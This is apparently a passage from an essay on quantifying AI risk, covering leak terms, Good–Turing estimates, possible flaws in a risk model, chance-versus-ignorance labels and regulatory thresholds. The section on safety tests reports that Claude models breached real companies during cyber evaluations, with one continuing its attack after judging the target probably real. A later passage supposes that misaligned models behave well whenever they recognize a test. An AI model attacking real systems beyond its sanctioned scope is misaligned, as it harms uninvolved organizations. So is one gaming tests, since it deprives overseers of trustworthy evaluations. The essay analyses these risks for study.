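Analysts can also give unlisted causes a number. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it, a leak term is the probability that an event happens when none of its listed causes does. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) recommends one on the grounds that such a network is never complete. If each cause works independently, then:

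P(event) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first listed cause is enough to produce the event, and so on.

Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting in, with and without a leak probability of 5% for all other methods.

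| Defenses | No leak term | Leak of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method blocked | 44% | 47% |
| Tricks on employees blocked | 20% | 24% |
| Both methods blocked | 0% | 5% |

The leak adds little to the total risk while the listed methods are open, but it is the only risk left once the company has blocked them. An analyst who sets the leak to zero will therefore overrate defenses and wrongly conclude that blocking both methods makes the network impossible to enter.

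Murray and colleagues set every leak term to zero for simplicity. They acknowledge that these terms matter and do not claim to have included every path to a successful attack. Experts had suggested to them that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-written worms. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favored historically common scenarios, but they argue that novel ones were probably a "fairly small part of the risk universe" over the following 12 months.

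That may be a reasonable judgment, but if novel scenarios make up even 5% of the risk, a model that omits them would underestimate the total by about 5%. Modelers could at least add an estimate of the missing risk to the total, even if they have no basis for adding a leak to each step.

### Estimating the size of the gap

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, get the missing number by subtraction. An engineer first judges a system's total chance of failure from experience with similar systems, then compares it with the chance of failure from listed causes. If listed and unlisted causes act independently:

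unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

The best launch vehicles have historically failed about once in 200 launches. Suppose the causes of failure listed in an analysis of a new rocket have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. If an engineer expects the rocket to do no better than the historical best, unlisted causes have a probability of about 0.4%, four times that of the listed ones. Such a gap is realistic, since early risk assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent.

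The method depends on a credible total. Everett and Dezfuli don't see this as much of a restriction, because they think anyone without a view of the total has no grounds for suspecting that causes are missing. Their argument is plausible for rockets, which usually develop from earlier designs. It is less convincing for AI, where an analyst can see that nine scenarios are not the whole list without any idea of the total. Recorded losses could supply a total for ordinary cybercrime, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

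If surprises happen often enough, an analyst can estimate their frequency directly. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events)

Suppose the company has logged 50 minor incidents and sorted them by cause. Five causes occurred repeatedly and account for 45 of the incidents. Another five causes occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next incident will have a new cause is 5/50, or 10%.

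The reasoning relies on exchangeability, the assumption behind de Finetti's theorem, which here means that the order of the incidents carries no information. Any of the 50 was therefore equally likely to come last. The last incident would have had a new cause only if that cause appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of five incidents. The fiftieth incident therefore had a 10% chance of having a new cause, and the chance for the next one is about the same.

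The estimate is only as good as several assumptions:

- **Stable conditions.** A new AI model or a new group of attackers could bring more surprises than the log suggests.
- **Fixed categories.** If the analyst sorts incidents so finely that no two match, the estimate rises to 100%.
- **Complete records.** Staff may fail to recognize or log unfamiliar incidents.
- **Enough events.** With only five causes seen once, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about half its size.

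The estimate also doesn't indicate how harmful a new kind of incident would be. An analyst can't apply it to catastrophes themselves either, because it is 0/0 with none on record and would be 100% after one.

Where the assumptions hold, the rate of surprises is a frequency and needs the same two labels as the rate of misuse attempts. But a particular undiscovered flaw in the company's system either exists or doesn't, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. If it exists, every deployment that depends on the flawed part is exposed to it.

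### When the model itself is wrong

A model can also list every pathway and still combine them incorrectly. In the earlier example of a two-step attack, multiplying the average success rates gave 1%. The correct figure was 3.25%, because the same skilled attackers tended to pass both steps. Repeating the calculation a million times in a Monte Carlo simulation would only estimate the incorrect 1% more precisely. Every run would contain the same error, so the analyst can find it only by examining the model's structure or comparing its results with other evidence.

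Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for errors that nobody has found. A risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk also has to consider that it might not be:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

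Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million. An analyst thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it does:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possible flaw. If better engineering reduced the model's own figure to one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an estimate of total risk that low.

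Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the designers understood the physics but omitted a reaction involving lithium-7 from their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 megatons.

Ord and colleagues start their estimate of the chance of a flaw with retractions of scientific papers. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

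Ord and colleagues also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

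Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, since nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original bound. A reassuring conclusion can therefore be true even when the argument for it is flawed, and an analyst should not assume that the risk is high just because the argument fails.

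### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

Ord and colleagues argue that even crude estimates of the chance of a flaw in the argument, and of the risk if there is one, can change the conclusion. They acknowledge that both are hard to estimate, especially the risk if the argument is flawed. Anyone who uses the model's figure unchanged is also guessing, because they assume that a possible flaw adds nothing to the risk.

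They suggest working backward from the risk people are willing to accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, a newer accelerator near Geneva and their main test case, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it was, had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the risk of disaster when the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Supporters of the experiment would then need a reason to believe the risk was that low.

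The reply justifies including the extra term, but it doesn't tell an analyst how large the term is. In the example with a one-in-a-million result, the total depends heavily on the last guess:

| Risk if the model is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 in a million |

An analyst can choose a value by asking what they would believe if the model did not exist. The more likely they think AI catastrophe is on general grounds, the higher the value they would use. Two analysts may therefore disagree about the total even if they find the same fault in the model.

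Allowing for a possible flaw in a model can lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk, but there is an even chance that its structure is wrong, in which case the analyst would estimate 2%. The combined estimate is 11%. Ord and colleagues focus on very low estimates, where almost any alternative is higher.

Ord and colleagues argue that more work can make a risk acceptable even though no argument is certain, because independent arguments can shrink the doubt. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge in the way the danger required. If they could lose it, natural black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There would be a danger only if all three arguments failed. Multiple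 arguments help less if they share an assumption, as with ten safety studies based on one theory.

The label matters when an analyst applies the model's result to many deployments. Suppose the model puts the risk at one in a million for each of 1,000 deployments, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed and the risk for each is 1 in 100. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 0.2%, with 0.1% from the model's own figure and 0.1% from the possible flaw. An analyst who treated the combined figure of 11 in a million as a separate risk for each deployment would get about 1.1%, because that calculation assumes that whether the model is flawed is independent from one deployment to the next.

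### Safety tests that reached real companies

In 2026, Anthropic discovered a pathway to harm in its own safety tests. On July 30, it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026), the company found breaches in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest breach took place in April.

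The models had instructions to find hidden data in a simulated network and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left a connection open on machines belonging to Irregular, a company that runs such tests. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until July, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

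In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the system was real.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had been given false information. That explanation fits the third model better than it fits Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after judging that it was probably in a real environment. An analyst would need separate inputs for whether a test is properly isolated and for what a model does if it isn't.

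None of SaferAI's nine models covers this pathway, because each begins with a number of human attackers and so cannot simulate an attack that nobody intended. Halstead and Righetti's worm model also counts only human attackers, and Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that people have deployed. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues is a procedure for finding scenarios, and an assessor using it might have identified this one. These are only a few examples, and other people may have foreseen the danger. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, which suggests that their designers had at least considered what might happen if they were not. In NRC's terms, the pathway may have been a known gap in the models.

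The incidents also don't refute Murray and colleagues' late-2025 judgment about the following 12 months. Experts had suggested to them a novel scenario that included an AI agent acting as the attacker, and within the year this had happened at two AI companies. But the judgment was about the share of risk, and the reported damage from Anthropic's tests looks small compared with a year of ordinary cybercrime.

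Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but an analyst shouldn't use that as the breach rate for future tests. It depends on a configuration error that Anthropic has since found. What matters now is whether another undiscovered error exists. Suppose the analyst has a 10% credence that one does, and that 1 run in 10,000 would then cause a breach. Over 20,000 runs, the chance of at least one breach is:

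0.10 × (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 8.6%

Treating the error as a fresh possibility in each run would give about 18%.

The six runs also show how much the Good–Turing estimate depends on the choice of categories. If an analyst counts each of the three incidents as a different kind, two kinds occurred once, and the estimated chance that the next breach will be of a new kind is 2/6, or 33%. If all six runs count as "a test with an open connection", the estimate is zero. Six runs are too few for either figure to be reliable, and four of them shared the same scenario.

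The record of incidents was also incomplete. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. A count of known incidents made in June would have included none from these tests, although the first breach happened in April.

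## When the classification changes a decision

Someone who has to make one irrevocable choice and wants to minimize expected harm needs only one probability for each outcome. It makes no difference whether that probability comes from chance or ignorance. If every decision were like this, analysts would have little reason to label their inputs.

The objection follows from the formula for expected harm:

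expected harm of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome) × (harm if it happens)

Neither label appears in the formula. Suppose the company must decide whether to run an AI system for one month, with no time for tests and no way to stop early. An incident would cause a loss of 100 units. The system with the long record and the possibly misaligned model both have a 2% chance of an incident, so the expected loss is 2 units for either. The company should run either system if the benefit is more than 2 units and neither if it is less. Someone who particularly fears large losses can use a number higher than 100, and the argument still holds.

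The objection is therefore correct for this kind of choice, but an analyst may still need the labels to calculate the probability. The chance of at least one incident over 12 months is 21.5% for the long-record system and 9.3% for the other, because only the second figure depends on a fact that stays the same all year.

The objection also assumes that a probability is available. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for some risks from advanced AI, people may be able to list the possible events but not assign them probabilities, and that nobody has thought of some other events. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but labeling the figure would not make it more reliable.

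### Relabeling the inputs for a reactor weld

*Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) tests whether classifying uncertainties as chance or ignorance affects the results of a safety analysis. It uses a model of a weld in a nuclear reactor's cooling system. The model calculates when a crack starts, how fast it grows, and what pressure would burst the weld after 60 years.

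They ran the model with seven different sets of labels, keeping the probability distribution of every input the same. They labeled all the main inputs aleatory in one set, all epistemic in another, and a mix of the two in the rest. In an eighth case, they also made the distributions of two inputs uncertain. For each case, they ran a two-loop simulation with 3,000 outer draws and 3,000 inner draws for each outer draw, which gave 9 million bursting pressures.

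When they pooled all 9 million results, the labels made practically no difference, as the single-probability objection implies. When they instead averaged over chance first and then asked how uncertain that average was, the labels did make a difference. A cautious engineer might want a pressure that the average exceeds with 95% probability. That pressure varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the reactor's normal operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals.

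To see why in a simpler case, suppose a weld is equally likely to burst at 60 or at 100 megapascals. If the uncertainty is aleatory, the average is 80, and the engineer can be certain that it exceeds 70. If the uncertainty is epistemic, the average is either 60 or 100, and the engineer can be only 50% confident that it exceeds 70. A rule requiring 95% confidence would accept the weld under the first classification and reject it under the second.

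Unwin and colleagues concluded that relabeling uncertainties in analyses of this kind is likely to change the results used for decisions, so engineers need a consistent and defensible way to choose labels. The conference version, *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, reaches the same conclusion.

The evidence comes from one simplified model. For several inputs, the engineers had no published range and allowed 10% either side of a standard value. They also did not model a real decision with costs and benefits, so the study shows that cautious summaries depend on the labels, but not that any plant operator would have acted differently. Some of the labels they tried are also less reasonable than others for a given decision. The stress left in one existing weld is fixed, so uncertainty about it is epistemic for an operator deciding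 whether to replace that weld. For a regulator writing a rule for hundreds of welds, the stress varies from weld to weld, and that variation is aleatory.

### Testing before release

The labels can change a decision when the company can learn something before it acts. Suppose a year of operation brings a benefit of 5, and having any incidents during the year costs 100. Without further information, the company should not run either system:

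Long record: 5 − 0.215 × 100 = −16.5

Possible disposition: 5 − 0.093 × 100 = −4.3

Now suppose a perfect test can reveal whether a model has the harmful disposition. There is a 90% chance that the new model passes, in which case the company runs it safely and gains 5. Otherwise the company cancels the release and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.90 × 5, or 4.5, so the company should be willing to pay up to 4.5 for the test.

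The same test is worth nothing for the long-record system, because the company already knows its rate. That system would be worth running only if engineers cut its monthly chance of an incident from 2% to about 0.4%. Money for the new model should go first to testing, and money for the long-record system should go first to repairs.

Real tests make mistakes. A misaligned model has a 93% chance of an incident within a year, so releasing one is worth 5 − 93, or about −88. If the test misses a share m of misaligned models and wrongly rejects a share f of aligned ones, releasing only models that pass is worth:

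0.90 × (1 − f) × 5 − 0.10 × m × 88

| Misaligned models the test misses | Aligned models it rejects | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 50% | None | 0.1 |
| 60% | None | 0, because the company should not release even a model that passes |

Missed cases matter more than false alarms here because each one causes a much larger loss. A test that never raised a false alarm would still be worthless if it missed slightly more than half of misaligned models. This could easily happen if some models behave well whenever they recognize a test. An analyst who thinks half of misaligned models would behave this way should value even an otherwise perfect test at about 0.1.

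The company could also learn by releasing the model and withdrawing it after the first incident. The first year of this plan would be worth −4.3, but after a year without incidents the model would probably be safe, and over three years the plan would be worth about +4. The long-record system would lose money in expectation every year. So for a possibly misaligned model, a first-year loss can be worth accepting if the harm is recoverable and the company can use what it learns. But the harm may fall on customers or the public, and if the first incident is a catastrophe, the company will learn too late to prevent it.

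### When large accidents are disproportionately bad

A hospital might cope if its own software fails, but not if the software at a hundred hospitals fails on the same day. In such cases, harm grows faster than the number of failures, so the expected number of failures is a poor guide to the harm.

In the earlier example, 1,000 deployments had an expected one failure a year whether the failures were independent, depended on a possible shared flaw, or all followed from a single fact. If harm equals the number of failures, expected harm is therefore 1 in all three cases. If harm instead equals the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are 100 times as bad as one, expected harm is about 2 with independent failures, 101 with the possible shared flaw, and 1,000 when all failures follow from a single fact.

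Some regulators deliberately set stricter limits for larger accidents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a limit for Dutch nuclear plants:

maximum annual probability of 10 × N deaths = 1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

The probability of an accident that kills 10 people must be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 1,000, the limit is 10,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion.

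Suppose this limit applies to 100 facilities that all use one AI model. Each has a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an accident that would kill ten people. If the accidents are independent, the annual chance of an accident at any of the facilities is 1 in 100,000, which just meets the limit. If a shared flaw would cause all 100 accidents at once, the annual chance of 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit for that many deaths. Expected deaths are the same in both cases.

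A decision-maker still needs only one probability for each possible death toll, as a defender of the single-probability objection can point out. But calculating those probabilities requires knowing which inputs the facilities share.

### When a rule limits a frequency

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to all the hours a fleet flies. A regulator who wanted a similar rule for AI would have to decide how to apply it to a 10% credence that one model is misaligned.

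The regulator could apply the limit to the average of the possible rates, or could require a certain confidence that the actual rate is below the limit. The table shows which of the company's two systems would pass if the limit were an incident in 5% of months, and which would pass under a stricter limit of 1%.

| Requirement | Long record, 5% limit | Possible disposition, 5% limit | Long record, 1% limit | Possible disposition, 1% limit |
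|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate is within the limit | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 90% confidence that the actual rate is | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 95% confidence that the actual rate is | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The long-record system's rate is known to be 2%, so the confidence requirement makes no difference to its result. The possibly misaligned model's rate is either zero or 20%, so its result depends on whether the regulator will tolerate a 10% chance of the higher rate. Under the 1% limit with 90% confidence, only the possibly misaligned model passes, because the requirement does not account for how bad the remaining 10% of cases would be.

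Using the average makes sense for a regulator who oversees hundreds of models with independent dispositions, since incidents would occur in about 2% of months, counted across all the models. If everyone uses copies of the same model, the fleet's actual rate will never equal the average. A confidence requirement is more informative then, but the regulator should combine it with a limit on the worst plausible rate.

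Applying the aviation limit to a credence would require extraordinary evidence. If a possible flaw would cause one catastrophe every 1,000 hours, a 10% credence in the flaw gives an average of one catastrophe every 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the limit. To meet the limit on average, the developer's credence in the flaw could be at most one in a million. It is hard to see what test of a present-day AI model could justify a credence that low.

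Another approach is to compare the chance of at least one catastrophe over the fleet's whole life. A fleet that flies 100 million hours at exactly the aviation limit has about a 9.5% chance of at least one. A 10% credence in a flaw that is certain to cause a catastrophe during that time gives a 10% chance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) mentions a theory that links the probability that a system is free of faults to its reliability in this way. However, the fleet at the limit would probably have only one catastrophe if it had any, while a flawed fleet could have many before somebody grounded it.

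The period a rule covers can also decide which system passes. Both systems meet a 2% limit for their first month. Under a 10% annual limit, the possibly misaligned model passes at 9.3% and the long-record system fails at 21.5%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon could take several years and so fall outside that period.

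### Thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They think risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself. Setting one in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones.

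They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, they should inform decisions but not determine them. They also favor a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harm. This advice is sensible, but a company that follows it still has to specify whether a likelihood limit applies to an average or must hold with a certain confidence.

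Most existing thresholds are less precise. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare companies' thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks and find that most describe capabilities. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, is reached if a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing, has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". Magic gives a reference population but doesn't specify what frequency of success counts as "substantial".

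*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. A regulator could then compare two models for the coming year without knowing how much of each estimate reflects ignorance. But the regulator would still need the chance and ignorance labels to decide whether more testing was worthwhile. Expected damage in dollars also gives no extra weight to very large losses.

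The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the act's rules on these models was due to begin on August 2, 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to several steps that involve uncertainty:

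- **Estimates.** They estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a pair of numerical ranges, or a word such as "moderate".
- **Acceptance.** They normally define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add its propensities or risk estimates. They proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.
- **Safety margin.** They allow for later improvements in capability, for poor elicitation, for the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for safeguards that people might get around.
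- **Reporting.** They explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, what margins they used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgment. They also explain their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model.

These commitments cover many sources of ignorance but do not require a company to separate ignorance from chance. A company could report a probability of "2% to 10%" without saying whether the range covers possible values of one unknown rate or differences between good and bad years. A safety margin for poor elicitation is appropriate in the first case, but in the second the company might need a reserve for bad years instead.

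### How to report the inputs

An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by stating each input's population, date and label, and by giving the range due to ignorance separately from the spread due to chance. The table does this for the invented company, in the version of the example where the analyst does not know the success rate of misuse. All figures are for the 12 months after release.

| Input | Population | Label | Range due to ignorance | Spread due to chance |
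|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | Attempts using this model | Frequency, known | None: the average is 20 a year | 12 to 29 attempts in about 95% of years |
| Success of misuse | Those attempts | Frequency, unknown | 0.2% or 1.8%, equally likely | No successes in 96% of years at the lower rate, 70% at the higher |
| Harmful disposition | None: one version of the model | Credence | 10% that it is present | None |
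| Incidents if the disposition is present | Months of use by current customers | Frequency, assumed | None: 20% of months | 7% chance of a year without one |

The date matters because conditions change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often measure only the risk a new model adds to a baseline, and warns that total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive releases raised the current risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, although no single increase would look alarming.

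The analyst should also report a combined probability for anyone who has to make a single choice. If misuse and misalignment are independent, the company has about a 25% chance of at least one successful misuse or misalignment incident during the year. That figure is enough to decide whether to accept a fixed bet on the year, but not enough to decide whether to buy a test.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty makes a report harder to read. An executive may remember the 25% and forget the table, or may add the two kinds of range together as if they measured the same thing. Separating them also takes more work. Murray and colleagues already ask each expert for a best guess and a range for every input, and they would also have to ask how much individual cases vary around each average.

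When analysts doubt how to label an input, they can limit the work by starting with two runs of the model, one with the input labeled as chance and one as ignorance. If the company would make the same choice under both labels, they only need to note the label. If the choice changes, they should justify the label before spending time on a more precise number.
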